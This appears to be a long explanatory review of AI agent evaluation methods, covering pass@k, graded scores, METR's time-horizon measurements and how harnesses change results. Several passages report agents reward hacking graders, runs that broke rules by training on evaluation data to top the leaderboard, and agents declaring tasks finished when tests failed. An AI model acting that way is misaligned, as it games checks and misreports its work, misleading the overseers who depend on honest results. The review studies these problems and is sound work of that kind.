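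*DeltaSelect* (Conn, 2026) estimates the cost of detecting a known difference between two agents. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long coding tasks with four runs each, Claude Opus 5 at medium effort beats Gemini 3.6 Flash at high effort by 20.3 points. The 898 scored runs in that comparison cost $3,063.63. Conn's method selects tasks on which a single run tends to track the full benchmark score, and gives partial credit for the share of new tests that pass. Conn projects that running each agent once on nine such tasks would detect the difference for $113.08.

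The projection is probably optimistic, because he ranked the tasks using the same published results. The difference is also unusually large. Detecting a 5-point difference with the same noise would take about 16 times as many runs, costing around $1,900 on those nine tasks.

Conn also used the method to improve the instructions for a coding agent, with one run on each of eight tasks. The score rose from 36.5% to 42.4%, but the estimated standard error of that gain was 5.9 points, as large as the gain. Rerunning a plainer set-up without changes moved its score by 5.6 points. The fall in cost was much clearer, since the new version was cheaper on all eight tasks and cost 58% less overall. A small task set can thus show a saving even when it's far too small to show whether quality changed.

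### One success in k tries, or k successes in a row

An average pass rate doesn't reveal whether an agent fails the same tasks every time or fails at random. Two further measures do. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k runs on a task succeeds. The second, pass^k, is the chance that all k succeed. Both are averages over tasks, and for k = 1 both equal the ordinary pass rate. Two invented agents with the same 70% pass rate can be very different:

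| Agent | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% chance on every task | over 99.9% | 5.8% |
| always solves the same 70% of tasks | 70% | 70% |

The 5.8% is 0.7 to the eighth power. Real agents fall somewhere in between, so the pass rate alone doesn't determine pass^k. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate it by counting combinations of runs. If an agent passes a task in 7 of 10 runs, there are 252 ways to choose five of those runs, and in 21 of them all five are passes. The estimated pass^5 for that task is therefore 21/252, or 8.3%.

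One of their agents, built on DeepSWE-preview, had a pass rate of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If the agent had been equally likely to pass every task, its pass@5 would have been about 88% and its pass^5 about 0.5%. Much of the agent's failure is therefore predictable from the task, but far from all of it.

The relevant measure depends on whether someone can check the result before it takes effect. A programmer with a good test suite can run an agent five times and keep a version that works, so pass@5 is relevant. When an agent issues refunds without review, every run takes effect, so pass^k is closer to what the company needs to know.

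In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) treat this consistency as one part of reliability. The other parts are robustness to changes such as reworded instructions, predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results) and safety. The team tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running every task five times. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a test for general assistants, and 26 from the airline part of τ-bench, leaving out 24 airline tasks known to contain errors.

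The consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of its runs that pass. It is 1 if all five runs agree, 0.36 if four pass and 0.04 if three do. An agent that always fails also scores 1, so the score only makes sense alongside a pass rate. Using only five runs also inflates the score. A task with a 50% chance of passing scores 0.2 on average, but would approach 0 with more runs.

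Even so, consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench over the two years and hardly at all on GAIA, although accuracy rose a good deal. The agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but took them in different orders. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success, improved noticeably. Each benchmark had only one harness, so the study can't show how much of the inconsistency comes from the models. Also, 26 tasks is a small sample for judging a trend.

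### What a pass/fail result discards

One task in Terminal-Bench 2.0 asks the agent to speed up a slow database query. The test times the new query, compares the time with a threshold, and then discards the measurement. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) found that the tests for 18 of the benchmark's 89 tasks measure a quantity in this way. They reran 13 of these tasks in Terminus 2 with four models, changing the tests only to print the number. On one task, three models passed every run, but Claude Opus 5 typically achieved a 10.9-fold speed-up, while the other two achieved 1.3-fold, about the same as the reference solution.

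They propose to keep pass/fail as an entry condition and then grade the quality of what passes:

score = log(J / J_base) / log(J_ref / J_base), limited to the range 0 to 3.

J is the measured quantity, J_base is its value for a simple baseline, and J_ref is its value for a strong reference solution. A run that fails the entry condition scores 0. Suppose the baseline query takes 8 seconds and the reference solution takes 2. An agent that cuts the time to 4 seconds scores 0.5, one that matches the reference scores 1, and one that reaches 1 second scores 1.5. Each halving of the time adds 0.5, and the upper limit keeps one extreme result from dominating the average.

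Dong and colleagues tested the score on existing runs by counting how many "tiers", or groups distinguishable by their results, the top ten agents formed. One benchmark had only seven models.

| Benchmark | Runs that beat the reference | Tiers, pass/fail | Tiers, graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 47.8% | 1 | 3 |
| AlgoTune (faster algorithms) | 70.6% | 2 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency (faster code; seven models) | 36.3% | 4 | 4 |
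| MLE-bench (machine-learning contests) | 10.8% | 4 | 3 |

The graded score clearly helps on ALE-Bench, where the pass mark was the median human contestant and five models passed 39 of 40 problems. Raising the pass mark to the contest winner's level separated the newest models into two tiers, but gave 89% of the older ones zero. On SWE-fficiency, the graded score separated models into no more tiers than pass/fail did, and on MLE-bench it produced fewer, because a few extreme results made the models harder to tell apart. A graded score can add little on METR's tasks, since only 3.7% of runs beat the reference. Many tasks have no measured quantity to grade, including all 30 in a sample from SWE-bench Verified.

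For such tasks, giving partial credit for tests passed can recover some information. In Conn's analysis of DeepSWE, a single run tracked the full benchmark score reasonably well on 22 of the 113 tasks when he used the share of new tests passed, compared with 11 when he used pass/fail. But finer grading does not remove the variation between reruns. The flight-delay task has a continuous score, and it still took dozens of runs to tell its harnesses apart.

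Graded scores also raise the reward for cheating. In the flight-delay study, 10 of the 312 runs broke the rules, for example by training on data reserved for evaluation, and these 10 included the seven highest-scoring runs. The best of them reached 0.8293, compared with 0.7695 for the best rule-abiding run and 0.7148 for the starting program. For measures like this one, Dong and colleagues recommend a linear version of their score. With the starting program as the baseline and the best rule-abiding run as the reference, the top rule-breaking run scores 2.1 and a typical honest run about 0.5. Unless the entry check excludes it, the rule-breaking run therefore counts as much as four typical honest runs, whereas pass/fail grading would have given it one pass at most.

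## How are human working times turned into a "time horizon"?

A pass rate of 60% means little without knowing how hard the tasks are. METR places easy and hard tasks on one scale, based on how long they take humans. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time, so any error in the human times carries over into the result.

### Timing people and running agents

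METR introduced the method in March 2025 with a suite of 170 tasks, described in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). One of the shortest tasks, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes a person three seconds. Fixing a fault in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and working out from examples how to convert a set of data takes 56 minutes. Writing graphics processor code to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

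To get these times, METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and asked them to work as quickly as they could. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts only, which gives one slow person less influence than an ordinary mean would. If three people finish in one, two and eight hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 8, or about 2.5 hours, while the ordinary mean is about 3.7. If nobody completed the task, a researcher estimates the time, sometimes with an expert's help.

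METR first chooses a harness for the AI model using a small, separate set of tasks. It then runs each task in the main suite about six times (eight in the original paper) and scores each run as a pass or a fail. In some runs, the model satisfies the grader without doing the work, which METR calls reward hacking. Under the procedure for METR's second suite, TH1.1, language models, keyword searches and staff flag suspicious runs. Several people then review those runs and decide whether to change the scores.

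METR then fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b (log₂ h − log₂ t))).

Here t is the human time for the task, and h and b are fitted separately for each agent. The logarithms are base 2, so the inner bracket is the number of times t must be doubled to reach h. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability of success is 50%, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. The slope b determines how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. Similar tasks get less weight in the fit, so a family of 16 variants counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

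Suppose an agent has h = 4 hours and b = 0.6. A one-hour task is two doublings shorter than h, so

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.6 × 2)) ≈ 77%.

A sixteen-hour task is two doublings longer, and the same calculation gives a 23% chance of success. For an 80% chance, b times the number of doublings must equal ln 4, or 1.39, so the task must be 1.39 / 0.6 ≈ 2.3 doublings shorter than four hours, which is about 48 minutes. This agent's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, in line with the original paper, where 80% horizons were four to six times shorter.

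The curve is fairly flat, so a small change in success rate changes the horizon a lot. If the agent passed 55% of four-hour tasks instead of 50%, and the slope stayed the same, its 50% horizon would rise from four hours to about five. A slightly better harness could cause that increase, and so could a few cheating runs that reviewers missed.

A 50% success rate on two-hour tasks is an average across those tasks, and a model's chance of passing any one of them can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take humans 90 minutes to three hours, it passed about a third on every attempt, failed about a third on every attempt, and had mixed results on the rest.

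### From TH1 to TH2

To find how fast horizons grow, METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against the model's release date. In the original study, horizons rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. The fitted line gave a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* replaced this first suite, TH1, with a larger one, TH1.1. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, often because the instructions were confusing or the grader was easy to cheat.

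| | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of these, timed with people | 6 | 5 |
| Doubling time, models since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Doubling time, models since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time, models since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The long-run figures agree partly because METR reused the TH1 results for the oldest models. For models released since 2023, growth looks faster on TH1.1. The horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes. METR also changed its evaluation framework, but attributes most of the change in horizons to the new tasks and to chance. It thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, so the two suites measure slightly different things.

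The best agents soon exceeded the range that TH1.1 could measure reliably, too. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR released its next suite, TH2, on 20 November 2026 with an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which also covers its capability index, the MCI. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news article that draws on a report by The Information, the suite adds tasks with much longer estimated human times. GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons double roughly every 3.6 months.

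A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, means a tenfold increase each year, compared with about 3.3-fold at the old seven-month rate. That doubling time falls between the two recent TH1.1 figures, so the new suite gives no sign of a slowdown.

Forecasts based on the old rate now look slow. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated that the horizon would reach one month, or 167 working hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. That is only about two doublings from a 40-hour week, which would take a little over seven months at the new rate. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a January 2026 forecast for the end of the year, with a median of 24 hours and a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By March, Cotra, who has since joined METR, called the software forecasts much too conservative. A working week by November is at the upper end of the January forecast, though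 on a different suite.

### Too few long tasks

In early 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. This was the newest estimate on METR's chart and also the least certain. The upper end of the interval is more than twice the length of the longest task in the suite.

METR calculates the interval with a method called the bootstrap. It draws task families, tasks and runs at random from the real ones, allowing repeats, and refits the curve to this new sample. It does this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the horizons. When an agent passes most of the long tasks, the horizon depends on the few that it fails. Some samples contain hardly any of those, so the curve crosses 50% far beyond the longest task.

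Results on short tasks also affect the long end of the curve, and failures on them can raise a strong agent's 50% horizon. A steep logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so an occasional failure on one of them greatly worsens its fit. The fitted curve is therefore flatter, and for a strong agent it crosses 50% at a longer time. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) demonstrates this by changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes into successes. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

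METR tried about ten other ways of fitting the curve. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. A logistic curve with the same slope for every agent best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. METR had also found a mistake in its fitting that made all the curves slightly too flat. Correcting it in March 2026 cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

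A few tasks can change a model's horizon more than any of this. About 15% of the suite is public, so METR recalculated the horizons without those tasks, in case models had trained on them. Most 50% horizons moved by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's dropped from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from RE-Bench, five research-engineering tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign of memorization in simple checks. METR thinks the scores are probably genuine, since the model is good at optimization problems in general.

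Developers could also train for the kinds of task in the suite without seeing the tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR has published descriptions of the tasks in HCAST, the source of most of its longer tasks. The suite had few tasks that take people a few hours, and many of those were cybersecurity contests, so training on such contests could lengthen a model's horizon with little improvement elsewhere. Leaving out the public tasks does not test for this kind of training, because the private tasks cover similar subjects.

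METR accepts most of the points about long tasks. It considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty in its results, ahead of the choice of curve, and says that reasonable alternative curves generally give results within its published intervals. Its remedy is to add longer tasks, but these are slow to make. A commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* estimates that the incomplete set of human times for HCAST and RE-Bench took several researcher-years to collect. The commenter also expects longer tasks to be less valid, because most work that takes a person more than 16 hours is not fully self-contained.

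### Is a longer task harder for an AI?

The formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced log₂ t in the formula with a spline, a flexible curve, which they allowed to rise at varying rates but never to fall. In a second version, they used item-response theory, a method from educational testing that infers each question's difficulty from who answers it correctly. This version estimates a separate difficulty for every task, so two tasks with the same human time can differ in difficulty.

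In both versions, difficulty hardly changes for tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes and rises almost in a straight line elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

Nguyen and Fithian compared their versions with METR's same-slope curve on tasks left out of the fit. Their versions did better on all 12 measures of accuracy, though the advantage is too small to establish for most individual models. It comes mainly from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which date from around the time of GPT-4. The three curves nearly coincide for the strongest models, so the criticism changes the middle of the chart much more than its latest points. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth.

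*BRIDGE* (2026) found a strong overall relationship with a similar method. In its analysis of METR's data, a straight line in the logarithm of human time explained 81% of the variation in estimated difficulty (an R² of 0.81). The overall fit can be this strong even if difficulty is flat between 2 and 30 minutes, because that range covers only about four of the nearly 17 doublings between one second and 30 hours.

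Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of relative ability even where its labels in minutes and hours are inaccurate.

Difficulty could level off again or rise more steeply somewhere beyond 30 hours, and a straight-line fit would not reveal either change. In a note, METR calls human time a very imperfect proxy for how hard a task is for a model.

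### Errors in the human times

People vary considerably in how long they take to complete the same task. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. In TH1.1, expert estimates make up 29% of all human times and 26 of the 31 longest.

Such errors probably inflate the highest horizons. A task is more likely to rank among the longest if its time was overestimated, so that group will contain more overestimates than underestimates. METR tried to correct for this by adding artificial noise to the human times, measuring how much the horizons grew, and extrapolating back to zero noise. This lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. The extrapolation is very uncertain, and METR can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60% for the leading models. A cruder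 check, which treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, lowered recent horizons by only 10% to 15%.

Leaving out failed attempts has the opposite effect. In the original study, 272 of the 558 timed attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks failed. Suppose two people finish a task in two and three hours and a third gives up after eight. METR's rule gives about two and a half hours, although a typical person might well need longer. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%.

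The same analysis, published on LessWrong in late November, carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results, which widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%. If all the human times are wrong in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ from one another, horizons shift by a factor of 2.3 either way. A published horizon of four hours could then be anywhere from 1 hour 44 minutes to about 9 hours. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation.

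The trend is so stable because a constant error cancels out. If every human time is too long by a factor c, every horizon is too long by the same factor, and

log₂(c × h) = log₂ c + log₂ h.

Each point on the chart moves up by the same distance, and the slope of the line stays the same.

An error that varies with task length does change the slope. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, horizons doubled in around 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's tasks for models from the same period. One possible reason is that the SWE-bench times are estimates of how long engineers who know the code would take, and may underestimate a newcomer's time most on the easy tasks. ErnestScribbler suspects a similar bias in METR's suite. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, the times for long tasks are too short relative to those for short tasks, and horizons have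 been growing faster than the chart shows. Testing this would require data on who did which task, which ErnestScribbler has asked METR to provide.

*BRIDGE* estimates human times for tasks that nobody has timed. It infers a task's difficulty from models' results and converts that difficulty into human time, with each additional unit multiplying the time by 2.26. The method has produced times for SWE-bench Verified and three other benchmarks. Using these times to compute a time horizon would be partly circular, because a task that models often fail would get a long human time for that reason alone.

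### Which work the tasks represent

Even if the human times were perfectly accurate, people could still object that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. The tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions and have a result that a program can check. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the task. Among tasks of the same length, agents did worse on the messier ones. Yet people often share METR's chart to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers, as Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes.

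METR says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean an AI can automate jobs, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. It also notes that agents had improved at a similar pace on messier and tidier tasks. That evidence, which covers models up to early 2025, supports the doubling time better than the horizon itself. According to Faisal, in the November update, models still trail people on judgment-heavy work.

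Outside software, human time may not be a useful scale. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's attempt to apply its method to video understanding, where human time was only weakly related to whether models succeeded. They also cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same weak relationship across a broad range of paid work.

Within software, a time horizon depends on who is timed. In a small test on METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers to fix problems, and the agents' results were consistent with the contractors' times. At those ratios, a four-hour horizon based on contractors' times corresponds to 13 to 48 minutes of a maintainer's work.

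## How does a harness change what the same model achieves?

A harness changes the text a model receives and what happens to the text it produces, but it cannot change what the model learned in training. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a comparison of coding agents' source code, identifies 12 dimensions on which harnesses differ and warns that they depend on one another. Few experiments change only one dimension, so a measured effect is often the combined result of several changes.

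### Prompts, tools and edit formats

The system prompt tells the model how to work before it sees the task, and its length varies widely between harnesses. Liu and Han found that the system prompt and tool definitions together take up about 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. Every call to the model includes both.

Written advice seems to help small models. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) removed parts of a harness one at a time, using models with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters. Removing a file of lessons accumulated as the harness evolved lowered scores on held-out tasks by 0.120 for the smaller model and 0.076 for the larger one. Removing three custom tools lowered the smaller model's score by 0.090.

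A tool definition specifies which requests the model can make and in what format. For the invoice repair, one harness might require the model to quote the old line exactly and supply a new one, while another accepts any shell command. The first harness would reject a correct repair if the model got a single space wrong when quoting the old line.

Strong models can work around a missing tool. Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code on the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified. It solved 35 or 36 with all its tools, 36 or 37 without the file-editing tools, and 34 without the shell. Extra tools can also lower an agent's score. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, list a case from the company Vercel in which cutting an agent's tools from 15 to two raised its success rate from 80% to 100%. They also list a roughly tenfold gain from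 changing how a harness formats context and defines its tools. If that gain was in pass rate, the model must have passed about 10% of tasks or less before the change.

A mismatch of this kind may explain one of the largest gaps in *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026), which tests seven harnesses on office and software tasks. On its 274 general tasks, Qwen3.8-27B scored 65.1 out of 100 in OpenCode but only 25.9 in Goose, another open-source harness. For each of the other nine models, the gap between the best and worst harnesses was at most 9.5 points. Gaps were often wider on the remaining 26 tasks, which involve images or other media. Kimi-K3's gap on those tasks was 44.6 points. Yao and colleagues traced breakdowns in the Qwen runs to the choice of tools and to what happened after a failed call. Even when a corrected call worked, the agent sometimes did not finish the job.

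### What stays in the context

As a run gets longer, old command output leaves less room in the context window for new evidence. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) tested two configurations of the Yuj harness. The control sends the model the full conversation and stops the run when the conversation no longer fits in the context window.

The treatment keeps the full record in memory but sends the model a shorter version. Once the prompt fills half the context window, the harness cuts the middle out of older tool results. The newest four stay whole, and the length limit for each of the others halves each time its age doubles. In one run, this reduced a 26,684-character result to 512 characters. The treatment also prompts the model to try something else when it keeps repeating a failed command, and fixes a few predictable mistakes in commands.

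Lewis ran both configurations with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on the same 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with a limit of 480 seconds per attempt:

| Context window, tokens | Solved by control | Solved by treatment | Only control | Only treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 43 | 72 | 5 | 34 |
| 43,008 | 76 | 87 | 9 | 20 |
| 262,144 | 102 | 101 | 10 | 9 |

In the smallest window, the treatment solved 29 more tasks than the control. Widening the control's window to the largest size added 59 tasks, so better use of a small window provided about half the gain of a large one. The comparison across window sizes is rough, because Lewis ran them at different times. Without retuning, the treatment also solved more tasks in the small window with three other models: the total rose from 22 to 53 for Devstral, from 16 to 25 for Nemotron and from 32 to 54 for Qwen3.8. On 316 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, the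 treatment raised the total from 31 to 72 in a 49,152-token window, but the two configurations were again almost level in the largest window.

The small-window gain is too large to be explained by variation between runs, even though each configuration attempted each task only once. But the experiment can't separate the effect of shortening old results from the effects of the other changes. The treatment also took about twice as many turns as the control in the smallest window (6,517 versus 3,280), largely because control runs stopped when they ran out of space.

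A 20,480-token window is also tiny by current standards. Claude Code's system prompt and tool definitions would fill four fifths of it. Larger windows can still overflow on long tasks, but the agent may already be failing by then. In Liu and Han's runs with Qwen3.8-27B, mini-SWE-agent, which doesn't compact its history, overflowed a 131,000-token window on 11 of the 45 hardest tasks. Claude Code or OpenCode solved only three of those 11.

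### Errors and cut-off responses

A model that reasons at length can reach the maximum response length before producing a tool call. The harness must then handle the incomplete reasoning. In Liu and Han's runs of Qwen3.8-27B on 447 easier tasks from SWE-bench Verified, two harnesses did this differently.

In Claude Code, responses hit the limit 66 times, in 52 runs. The harness prompted the model to continue in 64 of those cases, and only one run ended at the limit. OpenCode does not send such a prompt. Its responses hit a 32,000-token limit in 38 runs. 34 of those runs ended there, and 33 of them failed. In 32 of the 34, the agent had not changed any files.

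With this model, OpenCode solved a smaller share of tasks than Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent, by 8 to 9 percentage points. The gaps shrink to 3.4 and 4.6 points if each comparison excludes tasks on which either harness hit a limit or lost a run to a technical fault. Limits and faults probably account for about half the gap.

Adding the missing prompt to OpenCode did not clearly fix the problem. Liu and Han reran 41 tasks that OpenCode had failed after a cut-off or without editing anything, twice with the prompt and twice without. The pass rate was 63.4% with the prompt and 58.5% without it, and the difference could easily be chance. The rate without the prompt was that high because most of the cut-offs didn't happen again. The prompt was used in only 15% of the new runs, although 33 of the 41 original runs had been cut off. In a separate check on 73 affected tasks, passes rose from 86 to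 99 out of 146 with a higher output limit, but this increase was not statistically significant either.

### Self-checks and helper agents

A harness can also make an agent check its work before submitting it. Zhang and colleagues compared two versions of a harness. Both had context compression and retries, and the fuller version also checked each step, validated the output and could return to an earlier state. Each model attempted the same 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks twice in each version.

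| Model | Without the checks | With the checks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 59.0% | 60.5% |

In the logs, agents without the checks sometimes submitted a repair that fixed the target test but broke others, or treated a test command that had selected no tests as a pass. The fuller harness often caught such errors while the agent could still act on them, which may explain why the checks helped. However, Kimi's gain of 1.5 points is small enough to be variation between runs, and the experiment can't show which of the additions helped the other two models.

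*Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* isolates one such control, an "exit gate" at the end of a run. Without it, the 4-billion-parameter model delivered a result on 73% of held-out tasks instead of 88%. For the 9-billion-parameter model, removing the gate made no difference beyond noise on the development tasks.

A check also misses anything it doesn't cover. In one Harness-Bench task, a participant had sent a revised résumé, and an earlier declaration was still valid. GPT-5.6 Luna, running in the Hermes harness, downloaded only the résumé, recorded the declaration as missing and sent an unnecessary reminder. It then checked the files it had downloaded and found nothing wrong. The same model in Goose kept both documents.

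A main agent can delegate a search to a helper agent, which reads the files and returns only its answer, so the rest of the search doesn't take up space in the main agent's context. Zhang and colleagues report that a search helper called WarpGrep added 2.1 to 2.2 points on SWE-Bench Pro for several models. The figures come from Morph, the company that makes WarpGrep, and the gain is about 16 of 731 tasks. Ten identical runs of one agent on SWE-bench Verified can differ by that much, although a similar gain across several models is harder to attribute to chance.

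### When a run stops

In *Autolab* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), agents sometimes submit too early and waste their remaining time, or never submit and may get no credit for their work. The benchmark has 36 tasks, each starting with a correct but poor solution that the agent has between two and 12 hours to improve. Scores run from 0 for no improvement to 1, and on tasks about speed, matching the human reference solution earns 0.5.

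Xu and colleagues ran four models in Terminus 2, Pi and mini-SWE-agent on 25 of the tasks. Models tended to submit too early in mini-SWE-agent, so the team rewrote its system prompt to tell the model not to submit its first working solution and to keep optimizing until it had used a meaningful part of its budget or matched the reference.

Kimi K2.6 averaged 0.64 in this modified harness and 0.21 in Pi. Compared with Terminus 2, the modified harness raised MiMo-V2.5's score by 0.20 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's by 0.13, but lowered GPT-5.4's by 0.03. In Pi, GPT-5.4 scored 0.50, while the other three models scored between 0.21 and 0.27. Greater persistence also made runs more expensive. A Kimi run cost an average of $2.05 in the modified harness and $0.40 in Pi.

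According to Xu and colleagues, repeated attempts help models that are weaker at solving a problem in one attempt, while GPT-5.4 has less to gain. That is hard to reconcile with their main results, where they attribute GPT-5.4's low score largely to stopping too early. If early stopping was the problem, a prompt discouraging it should have helped, unless the model ignored it. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the prompt from that of the harness, because only mini-SWE-agent received the new instructions.

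Encouraging persistence could backfire with models that already run out of time. In nine of 12 runs on GPU tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro spent so long reasoning that it took fewer than ten actions before the time limit.

### Do failures follow the harness?

If harnesses shape how agents work, the same harness might produce similar failures with different models. Vats and Golev (2026) tested this in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* with three harnesses and two models on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. In the table, the first number in each pair is for Qwen 3.6 Plus and the second is for MiniMax M2.5.

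| How the run failed | Goose | OpenCode | OpenHands-SDK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped without declaring the task finished | 20 / 15 | 15 / 16 | 3 / 1 |
| Declared the task finished, but tests failed | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 6 / 8 |
| Reached the time limit | 3 / 7 | 5 / 10 | 5 / 6 |
| Reached the turn limit | 1 / 8 | 0 / 0 | 6 / 6 |
| Crash or technical fault | 3 / 3 | 5 / 2 | 5 / 8 |

The patterns look similar across the two models. Vats and Golev conclude that Goose stops honestly when it is stuck, OpenHands-SDK accepts plausible but wrong solutions, and OpenCode submits only work that passes the tests.

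The failure classification doesn't support all of these conclusions. A failure counts as "declared finished" only if the log records a finish call. If Goose and OpenCode end a run with an ordinary message, as Codex CLI does, a confident but wrong answer would be counted in the first row. That would explain both rows of zeros without any difference in honesty. OpenCode also has zeros for the turn limit because it had no turn limit in this experiment, while the other two harnesses had to stop after 40 turns. The model matters too, since Goose's turn-limit failures rose from one with Qwen to eight with MiniMax.

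With both models, OpenCode averaged at least two turns per task in which the agent neither changed a file nor issued a new command, while Goose averaged 0.2 to 0.3. This difference doesn't depend on the categories above.

There is less evidence that different harnesses are better at different tasks. *What Compact MoE Models Reveal About Coding Harnesses* (2026) compared five harnesses on 413 coding problems. With a Qwen model, DeepSeek's harness and SWE-agent solved almost the same number, but each solved dozens that the other missed. Two runs of the same harness could differ by a similar amount. Liu and Han found that 13% of outcomes flipped between identical runs on hard tasks. At that rate, two runs would differ on about 54 of the 413 problems, with each run solving about 27 that the other missed.

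Liu and Han checked whether such wins repeat. In 12 cases, two harnesses got different results on the same task in both of two runs. The same harness won both times in five of these cases, and the winner changed in the other seven.

### A bad connection to the benchmark

These differences matter only if the agent's work reaches the grader in a usable form. The code that connects a harness to a benchmark is called an adapter. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenClaw, a general-purpose assistant, with the model GLM 5.1. OpenClaw scored 19.3% with a minimal adapter and 71.2% with a full one, averaged over three runs of 350 tasks. These figures come from the paper's current version; Liu and Han cite it as reporting 19.1% and 73.4%.

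With the minimal adapter, the model had to write its changes as a patch, a text format that lists the lines to remove and add. A wrong line number or a missing line break at the end can make the whole patch unusable, and 69.1% of the patches could not be applied. With the full adapter, the model edited the files directly and the benchmark software produced the patch from them. Fewer than 1.5% of these patches failed to apply.

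Most of the gap therefore has little to do with programming ability. Only 30.9% of the patches from the minimal adapter could be applied, but about 62% of those solved the task (19.3 divided by 30.9), which is not far below the score with the full adapter. The seven harnesses that Zheng and colleagues connected properly scored between 62.9% and 73.1% with the same model. The adapter made a difference of 52 points, about five times that range.

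A reader who saw only the 19.3% could easily conclude that OpenClaw was a terrible coding harness. Reporting the share of submissions that the grader could not process would reveal the problem and take almost no effort.

### Models in their developers' harnesses

A model may do better in the harness it was trained with. If its training included thousands of runs in one harness, it has had practice with that harness's tool names, edit format and error messages. In another harness, it has to follow unfamiliar instructions while solving the task.

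The clearest evidence comes from models fine-tuned on runs from a single harness. According to Liu and Han, a 2026 study by Thangarajah and colleagues found that these models lost up to 29 points when moved to another harness. Before fine-tuning, the models' scores varied far less between harnesses.

For models that developers sell, the evidence is mixed. Yao and colleagues cite AgencyBench, which found that proprietary models did best in their developers' own systems. Several more recent comparisons show little or no advantage:

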